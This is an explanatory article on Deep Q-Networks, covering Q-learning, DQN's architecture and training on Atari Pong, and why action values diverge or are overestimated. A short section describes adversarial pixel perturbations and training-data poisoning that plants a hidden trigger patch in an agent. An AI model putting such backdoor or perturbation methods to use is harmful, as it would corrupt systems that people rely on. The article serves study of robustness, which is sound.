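# Deep Q-Networks: how they learn action values from pixels, and why robustness studies use them

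## Background: learning from reward, Atari games and altered images

A Deep Q-Network (DQN) is a neural network that takes the last few frames of a video game and estimates how much reward will follow each action the player could take. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) at DeepMind introduced it in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* and tested it on seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. They used the same network design and training settings for all seven. DQN beat every earlier learning method on six of the games and a human expert on three. In 2015, the group extended the work to 49 games.

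DQN has since become a common test subject in a different line of research, on how trained agents behave when someone tampers with their input. Both lines draw on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving reward.

### Pong as a decision problem

Pong is a simple form of table tennis. The program that plays is the agent, and everything it acts upon is the environment. In the Atari version the agent controls the right paddle and the computer controls the left. The documentation page Farama Foundation's *Pong* lists six actions: do nothing, press the fire button, or push the joystick right or left, with or without fire. (Right and left move the paddle up and down.)

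The state is everything about the game at one moment that affects what can happen next, such as the positions of the paddles and the position and velocity of the ball. The observation is what the agent receives, here the picture on the screen. Ahilan (2023), in *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the agent generally has no access to the environment's state. In Pong, one frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is travelling, so two different states can produce the same picture. The usual remedy is to treat the last few frames as the state, and DQN uses four. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this method frame stacking and notes that anything older than those frames is lost.

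After each action the agent receives a reward, a single number. In Pong the reward is +1 when the ball gets past the opponent, −1 when it gets past the agent, and 0 otherwise, which is nearly always the case. An episode is one game, which ends when either side reaches 21 points. The return is the total reward in an episode, so a 21–15 win gives a return of +6, a 21–0 win gives +21, and a 0–21 loss gives −21. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions.

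These pieces make up a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, the rewards, and a discount factor. The essay *Pong from pixels* describes Pong as a graph whose nodes are game states and whose edges are possible moves between them, each with a reward. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a requirement on the state rather than on the world, so the state must include everything about the past that still affects the future. The ball's position alone does not meet this requirement, but its position and velocity together come much closer.

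The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts now. Starting at time t, the discounted return is

rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives in 15 steps is worth 0.86 now, and one that arrives in 17 steps is worth 0.84, so the agent does slightly better by collecting the reward sooner. *Reinforcement Learning* also gives a rule of thumb that an agent with γ = 1 − 1/T behaves roughly as if it had T steps left, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99. One agent step usually covers four emulator frames, and the console draws 60 frames a second, so the agent's horizon is about seven seconds of play. Training aims to maximize the discounted sum, but experimenters usually report the plain game score.

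### Action values and how to learn them

The action value, or Q-value, of an action in a state is the expected discounted sum of future rewards if the agent takes that action and plays as well as possible from then on. An agent that knows these values can choose the action with the highest value without searching through possible futures. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) calculated in *The Arcade Learning Environment* that searching just one second ahead, with 18 actions available on each of 60 frames, would take about 10⁷⁵ simulation steps.

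Action values have to agree with one another, and the Bellman optimality equation expresses how:

Q⋆(s, a) = E[ r + γ maxₐ′ Q⋆(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the present state, a the action, r the reward that follows, s′ the next state and a′ any action available there. E is the average over possible outcomes. In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state. Someone who knew all the probabilities could in principle solve these equations directly, one for each pair of state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* notes that this rarely helps, giving the example of backgammon, which has about 10²⁰ states and whose equations would take thousands of years to solve on a fast computer.

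Q-learning gets at the same values by trial and error, without the probabilities. In its basic form the agent keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. After each step it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate η sets how far the entry moves. Suppose η is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The ball is approaching, and the agent moves its paddle up, an action for which the table holds 0.40. Nobody scores, so r is 0. The highest entry for the next state is 0.80, so the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72, which exceeds the old entry by 0.32. The update moves the entry half that distance, to 0.56, and leaves every other entry unchanged.

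Repeated corrections spread the effect of a reward back to the values of earlier actions. *Reinforcement Learning* works through an example with three cells in a row and a reward of 1 beyond the last, using γ = 0.9 and η = 1. After the first episode, stepping out of the last cell has a value of 1. After the second, moving from the middle cell towards the last has a value of 0.9, and after the third, moving from the first cell towards the middle has a value of 0.81. In Pong, the stroke that wins a point comes many frames before the point, so the effect of the reward has to spread back through more steps.

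An agent that always took the action with the highest entry might never find out that another was better. The common fix is ε-greedy exploration. With probability ε the agent picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the one with the highest value. With ε = 0.1 and Pong's six actions, the agent takes the highest-valued action about 91.7% of the time and each of the others about 1.7%. The random moves do not distort the values the agent learns, because the update uses the best next action whether or not the agent takes it.

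Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that this procedure converges to the true action values with probability 1. Their theorem requires bounded rewards and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates for each entry must also shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The theorem also assumes that the values are stored in a table. Watkins had shown in 1989 that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly when the values are stored in other ways, and DQN does not use a table.

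### Atari screens and the end of the table

The agent plays the games through the Arcade Learning Environment, software that Bellemare and colleagues released to turn Atari cartridges into reinforcement learning problems. The environment runs on Stella, an emulator of the console. For each frame, it supplies an image 210 pixels high and 160 wide in up to 128 colours, the change in score, which serves as the reward, and a signal when the game ends. The agent then chooses one of up to 18 joystick actions. *CALE* (2024), which describes a later version of the software, explains that three positions on each of two axes make nine combinations, each with or without the fire button. Emulation can run at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times faster than a person plays. The games are deterministic, according to Farama Foundation's *Environments*, and an agent could score well by memorising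 a sequence of moves, so evaluators usually add some randomness.

The score is the only goal the software supplies, and this occasionally produces odd results. Bellemare and colleagues found that in Tennis the best of their simple policies and learning agents was one that did nothing, because a player who does not play loses no points.

A table is unworkable here because there are too many possible screens. Plaat's (2020) textbook *Learning to Play* gives the number of possible pictures as the number of shades raised to the power of the number of pixels. With 128 shades and 33,600 pixels, an Atari screen has 128 to the power of 33,600 possible pictures, a number with about 70,800 digits. Play produces only a tiny fraction of these, but the console's 128 bytes of memory can by themselves take about 10³⁰⁸ different values, which is still far too many for a table. What the agent learns about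 a ball at one height also doesn't change the table entry for a ball one pixel higher, so it would have to learn Pong again for every arrangement of the screen. Mnih and colleagues call the approach "totally impractical" for this reason.

An agent instead needs a formula with adjustable weights that takes a picture and returns action values, so that similar pictures tend to get similar values. Bellemare and colleagues used weighted sums of features that people had designed. In one scheme, they divided the screen into 224 tiles and recorded which of the 128 colours appeared in each, giving 28,672 yes-or-no features. DQN learns its own features from the pixels. It uses a convolutional network and adjusts the network's weights to bring the two sides of the Bellman equation closer together.

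A convolutional network passes small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. At each position it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights and adds the results, producing a new grid of numbers that shows where the filter's pattern occurs. For example, a filter with −1 to the left of +1 gives a large output wherever a bright pixel stands to the right of a dark one, as at the left edge of the Pong ball. Because the same weights apply everywhere, the network does not have to learn to detect that edge separately for each part of the screen. It then sets negative outputs to zero and feeds the grids to another layer of filters, which can respond to combinations of the simpler patterns. The final layers turn these grids into the outputs, in DQN one number per action. Training computes how the error would change with each weight and shifts every weight slightly in the direction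 that reduces the error.

### Small changes to the picture

Anyone who has the network's weights can use the same calculus to compute how its outputs would change with the brightness of each pixel, and then shift each pixel in whichever direction does the most harm. The result is an adversarial example, an input that somebody has deliberately altered slightly so that a trained model gets it wrong. Researchers first studied these with image classifiers, where a change too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. A DQN agent outputs action values instead of labels and takes the action with the highest value, so an alteration affects its play only if it changes which action ranks highest. In Pong, lowering all six action values by the same amount doesn't change the agent's choice, but a much smaller change that lifts "down" just above "up" can lose the point.

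To say how slight a change is, researchers use a norm, a way of turning a long list of pixel changes into one number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or ordinary straight-line distance. The perturbation budget, which most papers write as ε, is the largest size that an attacker may use. (It has nothing to do with the ε of ε-greedy exploration.)

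The choice of norm affects which image changes an attacker can make, though neither ℓ∞ nor ℓ2 measures what a person would notice. DQN shrinks each frame to 84 by 84 grey pixels and stacks four of them, which makes 28,224 input values. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 lets the attacker shift every value by one step on the usual 256-level grey scale. Shifting them all by one step gives a faint change across the whole screen, with an ℓ2 size of 0.66. Turning a single black pixel white has an ℓ2 size of 1, only about half as large again, but its ℓ∞ size is 255 times the budget. A small ℓ∞ budget therefore rules out painting over the ball, while an ℓ2 budget of 1 may not.

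A worst-case perturbation can change a network's output far more than random noise of the same size. If the output were a weighted sum of the 28,224 inputs, with weights of equal size and mixed signs, an attacker who knew the signs could shift every input in the harmful direction, and the small effects would add up. Random shifts would mostly cancel, and their typical total would be smaller by a factor of √28,224, which is 168. This figure is only an illustration, because real networks are not weighted sums, though many behave roughly like one for small enough changes. Good results under noise are weak evidence of safety from attack, because an agent can play well through visible static for this reason and still fail under an alteration that nobody can see.

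The attacks described so far alter the agent's observations. They don't alter the game itself, so they do harm only through the actions the agent picks after receiving a false picture. Once the attacker stops, the agent plays as before. An attack on training data happens earlier, when the attacker alters the frames, actions or rewards from which the agent learns. This damages the agent's weights, so the effect remains after the attacker has gone. The damage may not show in ordinary play. For example, an attacker can try to train in a hidden trigger, such as a small patch in a corner of the screen, so that the agent scores normally until the patch appears.

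### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied DQN in several ways, which support claims of different strength. Proofs cover every case that meets their assumptions, but those assumptions may not match the systems people use. Watkins and Dayan's proof, for example, assumes that action values are stored in a table, whereas DQN estimates them with a neural network. In controlled experiments, researchers remove or change one part of the method, retrain the agent and compare scores. Others inspect trained networks to find out which parts of the screen affect the action values. Attack and defence trials measure the return with and without an attacker, but a defence may succeed only because the attack was weak. Stress tests use noise, missing frames or modified games instead of an attacker. Comparisons with other agents and tasks help to show which findings apply beyond DQN on Atari.

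## How a Deep Q-Network is built and trained

Most later work uses the version of DQN that Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues described in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015). They used the same design and training settings for all 49 games but trained a new network from random weights for each game, so a DQN trained on Pong has had no training on Breakout.

### From the screen to the joystick

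The agent chooses an action on every fourth frame. When a game of Pong reaches frame 16, for example, the program compares frames 15 and 16 and keeps the larger value for each pixel and colour, which deals with flicker. The Atari 2600 could display only a few moving objects at once, so some games draw certain objects on even frames and others on odd frames, and a single frame may lack an object that is present in the game. Players did not notice because the phosphors on 1970s televisions faded slowly, as Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) explain in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*.

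Next, the program replaces each pixel's colour with its luminance, a single brightness value that is a weighted average of red, green and blue. It then shrinks the picture to 84 by 84 pixels. The 2015 version shrinks the whole screen, so the score stays in the picture, whereas the 2013 version cropped the picture to roughly the playing area.

The program stacks the result on the three images before it, from frames 4, 8 and 12. The blog post *Frame Skipping and Preprocessing for Deep Q Networks on Atari 2600 Games* (2016) clears up a common confusion: the stack holds the last four images the agent received, not the last four frames the console drew, and successive stacks overlap. At frame 20, the agent drops the oldest image and adds a new one. The four images span a fifth of a second, long enough for the ball to move visibly. Four consecutive frames would show much less movement, especially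 once shrunk. Mnih and colleagues say that stacks of three or five images also work.

The network turns the stack of frames into six action values, one for each joystick action in Pong. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value, and the emulator repeats it for four frames. The console runs at 60 frames a second, so the agent makes 15 decisions a second.

This repetition, called frame skipping, saves computing time. Running the emulator takes much less computation than running the network, so the agent can play about four times as many games in the same time. However, it can't react to anything within those four frames, and blinking objects can disappear. In 2013 Mnih and colleagues found that skipping four frames made the lasers in Space Invaders invisible because of how often they blink, so they used three for that game. The 2015 version, which takes the maximum over two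 frames, uses four for every game.

### The layers of the network

The network has three convolutional layers, a hidden layer of 512 units and an output layer. The stride of a filter is the number of pixels it moves between one position and the next. A filter of width f with stride s fits into an image of width n at

(n − f) / s + 1

positions along each side. The first layer therefore produces grids of (84 − 8)/4 + 1 = 20 numbers a side, the second (20 − 4)/2 + 1 = 9, and the third (9 − 3)/1 + 1 = 7.

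| Layer | Filters or units | Output | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 32 filters of 8×8, stride 4 | 20×20×32 | 8,192 |
| Convolution 2 | 64 filters of 4×4, stride 2 | 9×9×64 | 32,768 |
| Convolution 3 | 64 filters of 3×3, stride 1 | 7×7×64 | 36,864 |
| Hidden layer | 512 units | 512 | 1,605,632 |
| Output layer | one unit per action (6 in Pong) | 6 | 3,072 |

Each filter covers every grid in the layer below, so a filter in the first layer has 8 × 8 × 4 = 256 weights, and the layer's 32 filters have 8,192 in total. The whole network for Pong has 1,686,528 weights, plus 678 adjustable constants, one for each filter and unit. About 95% of the weights connect the 7 × 7 × 64 = 3,136 outputs of the last convolution to the hidden layer.

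A first-layer filter covers the same small patch of the screen in all four images, so it can respond to movement as well as shape. By the third layer, each number depends on a patch 36 pixels wide, less than half the screen's width, so only the hidden layer can combine the position of the agent's paddle with that of a ball on the far side. The network sets negative numbers to zero after each of these four layers but not in the output layer, because an action value can be negative.

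A DQN takes the state as input and has a separate output for each action, so one pass through the network gives the values of all the actions. The networks had between 4 and 18 outputs, depending on the game. Some earlier designs took both the state and an action as input and returned a single value, so the program had to run the whole network once for each action. One pass through a DQN takes about 9.3 million multiplications, so evaluating six actions separately would take about 56 million. With separate outputs, each extra action adds only 512 multiplications. The saving also matters in training, because every target requires the highest action value in the next state.

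### The training loop

Before play starts, the program sets aside a replay memory with room for a million transitions and gives the network random weights. It also makes a copy of the network, the target network. Then it repeats the following steps:

1. The agent picks an action by ε-greedy exploration.
2. The emulator repeats the action for four frames and returns the reward and the new screen, which the program processes and stacks.
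3. The program stores the transition: the old stack, the action, the reward, the new stack and whether the episode ended. When the memory is full, this overwrites the oldest transition.
4. It draws a batch of 32 transitions from the memory at random, each equally likely.
5. For each one it computes a target. If the episode ended there, the target is the reward. Otherwise it is the reward plus γ times the target network's highest action value for the next state.
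6. It adjusts the weights of the main network slightly to bring its estimates closer to the targets.
7. At fixed intervals it copies the main network's weights into the target network.

The published pseudocode performs steps 4 to 6 after every action, but *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex, 2017), which describes a reproduction of DQN, reports that the original program adjusts the weights only after every fourth action. The program also plays 50,000 random steps before learning anything, so that the network does not overfit to a handful of early transitions. Each episode begins with a random number of idle frames, up to 30, so that the agent does not always start from the same point.

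Replay memory addresses two problems with learning while playing. The first is that successive transitions are nearly identical. A batch from a single rally would contain 32 versions of the same situation, and training on it could worsen the network's estimates for other situations. Drawing each batch at random from the last million steps, about 18.5 hours of play, mixes transitions from many rallies and games.

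The other problem is that the network's current estimates determine what data it gets next. In an example from Mnih and colleagues, when the agent's best action is to move left, most of its new data comes from the left side of the screen. If the best action switches to moving right, the data shifts to the right side. This feedback can make the estimates get stuck or grow without limit. Training on old transitions from many earlier policies dampens it.

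Replay also makes better use of experience. The program draws 32 transitions for every four it adds, so it uses each transition about eight times on average before overwriting it. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, performance was much worse when the developers turned replay off.

Learning from old transitions requires an off-policy method, which can learn about one policy from data produced by another. Q-learning is off-policy because its target uses the best next action, regardless of which action the agent actually took next. Mnih and colleagues acknowledge that their replay memory is crude because it samples all stored transitions with equal probability and discards the oldest ones, regardless of how useful they are.

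### The loss and its gradient

The loss is the average squared difference between target and estimate:

L(θ) = E[ ( r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ) )² ]

Here θ stands for the weights of the main network and θ⁻ for those of the target network. The average E is over transitions in the replay memory, which the program approximates with its batch of 32. Write δ for the difference inside the outer brackets. The program treats the target as a constant, so only Q(s, a; θ) depends on the weights it is adjusting, and the gradient is

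∇L(θ) = −2 E[ δ ∇Q(s, a; θ) ]

The symbol ∇Q stands for the list of numbers that says how much the estimate would change with each weight. Stepping against the gradient, and absorbing the 2 into the learning rate η, gives the update for one transition:

θ ← θ + η δ ∇Q(s, a; θ)

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), which introduced a variant called Double DQN, gives the basic Q-learning update in the same form. This update generalizes the table update, which moves one entry by η δ. Almost every weight in a network contributes to many estimates, so correcting one estimate also changes others.

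Suppose the agent has just scored, so the reward is 1, and the target network's highest value for the next state is 2.0. With γ = 0.99 the target is

1 + 0.99 × 2.0 = 2.98

If the main network's estimate for the action was 2.5, the error δ is 0.48, and the update raises the estimate. If the estimate was 1.2, the error is 1.78. DQN clips errors to the range from −1 to 1, so the program uses 1, and the estimate rises by less than it would with the full error. If the episode had ended on this step, the target would be just 1. The estimate of 2.5 would be too high, and the program would clip the error of −1.5 to −1.

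The target network keeps the targets fixed between copies, so that they don't shift with every update. Consecutive stacks look alike, so an update that raises the estimate for one state often raises the estimates for the next. If the program used the main network for its targets in this example, an update might raise the estimate from 2.5 to 2.6 but also raise the best next value from 2.0 to 2.1. The target would then rise from 2.98 to 3.079, and the error would only fall from 0.48 to 0.479. If the next value rose by slightly more than the estimate, the error would grow, and repeated updates could push both values up indefinitely. With a frozen copy, the target stays at 2.98 and the error falls to 0.38. Some feedback remains because the new values enter the targets at the next copy, but the main network can move closer to one set of targets before they change.

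Error clipping keeps a few badly wrong estimates from causing very large changes to the weights. It is equivalent to replacing the squared error with the Huber loss, which is δ²/2 for errors δ between −1 and 1 and |δ| − 1/2 beyond that. The Huber loss keeps rising as errors grow, but its slope stays between −1 and 1. Drawing on its experience reimplementing DQN, OpenAI warns that the 2015 paper is easy to misread as saying to clip the loss itself. That makes the loss flat for large errors, so its gradient there is zero. The estimate of 1.2 would then never move, although it is further from the target than 2.5 is. OpenAI found this mistake in one DQN implementation, where it led to worse play.

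The program doesn't use the same step size for every weight. Its optimizer is a form of RMSProp, which divides each weight's step by a measure of how large or variable that weight's recent gradients have been. Roderick and colleagues write out the variant in the original code:

w ← w − η g / √(m₂ − m₁² + c)

Here w is one weight, g is its current gradient, m₁ is a running average of the gradient, m₂ is a running average of its square, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The quantity m₂ − m₁² estimates the variance of the gradient, so weights whose gradients vary more get smaller updates. The standard form of RMSProp leaves out m₁. Roderick and colleagues used this form and had to cut the learning rate from 0.00025 to 0.00005.

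The same formula explains an apparent conflict between later descriptions. *Averaged-DQN* (2016) lists a momentum of 0.95 for the 2015 setup, while Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018), who built the software package *Dopamine*, list zero. In most software, momentum keeps a weight moving in the direction of its recent steps. In the DQN code, the average that Roderick and colleagues call momentum appears only under the square root, where it affects the step's size but not its direction.

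### Clipped rewards and lost lives

During training, DQN counts every positive reward as 1 and every negative reward as −1. Scores differ greatly between games, and without this clipping a learning rate that suited Pong could be far too large for a game that awards thousands of points at a time. Clipping also means that no true action value can exceed 100 when γ = 0.99, because an agent that earned a reward of 1 on every step forever would have a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

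Reward clipping prevents the agent from telling a large reward from a small one. In Ms. Pac-Man, a dot is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200, but after clipping each counts as 1, so the agent learns to prefer two dots to one ghost. In such games, it learns to maximize clipped rewards rather than the score that researchers report. Machado and colleagues note that some earlier agents instead divided every reward by the size of the first non-zero one. This keeps the relative sizes but assumes that the first reward is typical.

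In games that give the player several lives, DQN treats the loss of a life as the end of an episode during training. The target for that step is the reward alone, with no estimate of future reward added. According to Roderick and colleagues, almost all Atari games except Pong give only positive rewards, so zero future reward is the worst possible outcome and the agent learns to avoid losing lives.

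Roderick and colleagues trained agents with and without this rule. In Breakout, the agent with the rule improved much faster at first. The other agent reached similar scores about halfway through training, though its scores varied much more. In Seaquest, a more complex game with longer episodes, the agent with the rule scored clearly higher throughout. When Castro and colleagues made a similar comparison, the rule affected DQN less than it affected a later agent, and it helped mainly in some of the simpler games.

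Treating a lost life as the end of an episode keeps the agent from learning that play continues and that it may go on to score. It also makes an episode's starting position depend on how well the agent has been playing. In Breakout, for example, a new life begins with whatever bricks are left from the last one. Machado and colleagues recommend ending episodes only when the game is over, partly because the life counter is game-specific information that a general learning method should do without. Pong has no lives, and its rewards are already 1, 0 or −1, so neither this rule nor reward clipping affects it.

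### Settings, memory and time

Mnih and colleagues chose their settings through informal trials on five games (Pong, Breakout, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Beam Rider), then used them unchanged on the other games. They didn't run a systematic search because it would have taken too much computation, and they thought better settings might exist. Castro and colleagues list these settings alongside their own package's DQN defaults. All steps in the table are agent steps.

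| Setting | 2015 DQN | Dopamine default |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor γ | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Learning rate | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |
| Batch size | 32 | 32 |
| Replay memory | 1,000,000 transitions | 1,000,000 transitions |
| Steps before learning starts | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Steps between weight updates | 4 | 4 |
| Steps between target copies | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Final ε in training | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Steps over which ε falls | 1,000,000 | 250,000 |
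| Length of training | 50,000,000 steps | 50,000,000 steps |
| Lost life ends episode | yes | no |
| Sticky actions | no | yes |

Sticky actions are one way to add randomness to the games. The emulator ignores the agent's choice a quarter of the time and repeats the previous action. Other researchers have changed other settings. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018), for example, describes experiments that skip five frames and give the agent all 18 joystick actions in every game.

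Two agents called DQN may therefore have trained under quite different rules, and the differences can change the outcome of a comparison. Castro and colleagues ran DQN and three later agents, including C51 and IQN, on Seaquest. C51 won by a large margin when each agent used its published settings, but IQN led from early on when they all used the same defaults.

The interval between target copies is ambiguous in the 2015 paper. The text gives it in weight updates, while Castro and colleagues list it as 10,000 agent steps. The program updates the weights only every fourth step, so 10,000 agent steps contain 2,500 updates and take about 11 minutes of playing time, while 10,000 updates take 40,000 steps, or about 44 minutes.

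The length of training has caused similar confusion. Mnih and colleagues report that they trained for "50 million frames", or around 38 days of game experience. At 60 frames a second, 50 million emulator frames would last only 9.6 days. The figures agree if "frames" means the images the agent received, one for every four the console drew:

50,000,000 × 4 / 60 ≈ 3,333,000 seconds ≈ 38.6 days

The settings that Castro and colleagues list add up to 50 million agent steps, and *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (2015) says DQN trained for 200 million emulator frames. Over those frames, which amount to 38 days of play, the program updates the network's weights about 12.5 million times.

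The replay memory holds a million images of 84 × 84 = 7,056 pixels, so at one byte per pixel it needs about 7 gigabytes. This assumes that the program stores each image once and rebuilds the stacks when it draws a batch. Storing both complete stacks with every transition would take eight images per transition, or about 56 gigabytes in total. *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* reports a measurement of about 9.8 gigabytes for the whole DQN program, which fits the smaller estimate.

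Training takes days on a graphics card. On Roderick and colleagues' machine, the original code needed about ten and a half days for one game and their own version about three. Without a graphics card, DQN made only about five decisions a second in the *Shallow Reinforcement Learning* tests, so 50 million steps would take 116 days. Roderick and colleagues' version averaged 19.7 points in Pong, against 18.9 for the original, and 6,309 against 5,286 in Seaquest, but only 339 against 401 in Breakout. They attribute the differences in score to the optimizer and learning rate.

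Scores rise unevenly over these days of training. Roderick and colleagues describe a Breakout agent that may average over 400 and then, after more training, only about 200. Mnih and colleagues dealt with this by keeping the weights that scored best in periodic tests. Scores fluctuate partly because DQN learns the values of actions rather than learning directly which action to choose. Suppose two actions have true values of 2 and 3, and the network estimates them as 0 and 1. Both estimates are wrong, but the agent picks the better action. If training then corrects the first estimate to 2 and leaves the second at 1, the estimates are more accurate overall, but the agent now picks the worse action. Such reversals happen easily when the true values are close together, as they often are when no single action matters much in the short run.

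### The 2013 version and earlier ideas

The 2013 network had two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, and a hidden layer of 256 units. For Pong, that makes about 680,000 weights, 40% of the 2015 network's total. Both networks were trained with the same batch size, the same decrease in ε from 1 to 0.1, clipped rewards, and a replay memory of the last million frames. The 2013 network trained for 10 million frames, a fifth of the 2015 figure if both papers count frames the same way.

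The 2013 version had no separate target network. In the paper's equations, the weights used to compute the target stay fixed only from one update to the next, and in its pseudocode the current network computes the targets. The agents still learned successfully, and Mnih and colleagues saw no estimates grow out of control in any of the seven games.

Between the first version and the 2015 version, average scores rose from 168 to 401 in Breakout and from 1,705 to 5,286 in Seaquest. Pong scores had little room to rise because the first version already averaged 20 out of a possible 21. These scores don't show which change helped, because the network, the target rule and the length of training all changed. The 2015 version beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games and reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29.

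Many of DQN's components are older than DQN itself. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon used a neural network with one hidden layer to estimate the value of backgammon positions. It learned by playing against itself and reached a superhuman level. The same approach did less well at chess, Go and checkers, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice forced the program to explore. Later results showed that Q-learning with a neural network could diverge, and most of the field turned to weighted sums of features, which had better convergence guarantees.

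Long-Ji Lin had already combined Q-learning with experience replay and a simple neural network in the early 1990s, but the input was a short list of numbers instead of an image. According to Roderick and colleagues, researchers at that time used replay mainly to spread the effect of rewards back to earlier steps faster. DQN also uses it to break up runs of similar transitions, by drawing stored transitions at random.

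DQN's closest predecessor is neural fitted Q-iteration, which Martin Riedmiller, later a member of the DQN team, published in 2005. It minimizes the same sequence of losses, with fixed targets in each round, but each round goes through the whole data set and trains the network from scratch, which is too slow with a large network and millions of images. DQN instead makes small updates to one network, each from 32 transitions, so the computation per update does not grow with the size of the memory. Researchers had also applied Riedmiller's method to camera images, but they first trained a separate network to compress each image into a few numbers. DQN uses the error in its action values to adjust every layer, including the filters that process the pixels.

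## Why the training works: proofs and ablation experiments

Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof for Q-learning does not extend to neural networks. *DQN and Atari Games* (Parr, 2025) describes 20 years of attempts to combine Q-learning with neural networks, which often ended in bad policies or in weights that grew towards infinity. DQN still has no guarantee against either failure. Theory explains what can go wrong and suggests remedies, but most of the evidence that DQN's parts work comes from ablations, in which researchers retrain the agent with one part removed.

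### How action values can grow without limit

Three ingredients together can make the estimates diverge, a combination known as the deadly triad:

- Function approximation: states share weights, so an update for one state also changes the values of others.
- Bootstrapping: the target for one state includes the agent's own estimate for the next state.
- Off-policy learning: the data come from other policies, so the agent may update some states too rarely.

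DQN has all three, because it uses a neural network, computes targets from its own estimates and learns from stored moves chosen by its earlier policies.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy devised an example in the 1990s with only two states and one weight, w. The estimated value is w in state A and 2w in state B. Every reward is zero, so the correct weight is 0. The agent always moves from A to B. Suppose it stays in B with probability 0.9, and otherwise the episode ends. Let γ be 0.99, the learning rate 0.1 and the starting weight 1.

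When the agent updates A, the target is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w. The estimate is w, so the error is 0.98w, and the update raises w by 9.8%. This brings A's estimate closer to the old target, but it also raises B's value, and therefore the target, by about twice as much. If the agent updates only A, w reaches about 11,500 after 100 updates.

Updates for B, by contrast, lower w by about 4.4% on average, because the average target is 0.9 × 0.99 × 2w = 1.782w, which is below the estimate of 2w. An agent that learns from each step as it plays visits B ten times for every visit to A, so w shrinks by roughly a third per episode. If the agent instead updates the two states equally often, w grows by about 5% on average with each pair of updates. The two cases differ only in the mix of data. With a table, B would have its own entry, and updating A could not change it.

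Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* that a target network slows the growth but doesn't stop it. If the agent updates only A and the frozen copy has a weight of 1, the target stays at 1.98 and the main network's weight settles there. After the next copy, the target is 1.98 × 1.98 = 3.92, so the weight nearly doubles with every copy.

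Van Hasselt and colleagues also added a second adjustable number, u, to the example, making the two values w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). When both states were updated equally often, the values first grew as before but then returned to the correct value of zero. Making a function more flexible can therefore allow it to recover instead of diverging, which may be relevant to a network with 1.7 million weights.

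Depth doesn't cause the problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point with Baird's counterexample, another small problem in which a weighted sum of features diverges. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, the root cause is that bootstrapping methods usually don't minimize any fixed objective. A Q-network's targets depend on its own weights, unlike the fixed labels an image classifier learns from.

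### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

Even when the values stay finite, the maximum in the Q-learning target pushes them upwards. Suppose two actions both have a true value of 0, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The higher estimate is 1 in three of the four equally likely cases and −1 in the fourth, so it averages 0.5 although the best true value is 0. With Pong's six actions, the highest estimate is −1 only if all six are too low, which happens in one of 64 cases, so the average rises to 62/64, or about 0.97.

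Bootstrapping passes this bias on to earlier states. If noise adds 0.1 to the maximum at every step, the bias B in the estimates settles where B = 0.99 × (B + 0.1). This gives B = 9.9, about a hundred times the error added at each step.

If every action's estimated value were off by the same amount, the ranking of actions would not change. In practice, the noise in the estimates differs between actions and states, so the agent tends to favor those whose values it overestimates.

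Double Q-learning reduces the bias by using one set of estimates to choose the action and another to value it. In the two-action example, a second set with independent errors would be too high for the chosen action as often as too low, so the average would be 0. Double DQN gets its second set from the target network:

target = r + γ Q(s′, a*; θ⁻), where a* is the action with the highest Q(s′, a′; θ)

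The main network chooses the action and the target network estimates its value. This split removes only part of the bias, because the target network is a copy of the main network and shares many of its errors.

### What convergence proofs assume

Some proofs do cover neural networks. In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) derived a condition under which the weights converge. The condition is that each update, on average, moves the weights closer to a fixed point, a set of weights at which the average update is zero. They split this condition into a part about off-policy data and a part about the network's curvature.

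With a single weight, the off-policy part is the average over the data of

γ g′ g − g²

where g is how much the present estimate changes with the weight and g′ is how much the next state's estimate does. This average has to be negative. For state A in the example above, g is 1 and g′ is 2, so it is 0.99 × 2 × 1 − 1 = 0.98, the same 0.98 that made the weight grow. When the data come from the policy the agent is learning about, g′² is no larger than g² on average, and the result is negative. Off-policy data can make g′ much larger than g.

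The curvature part is zero for weighted sums of features, but in a neural network it can take either sign.

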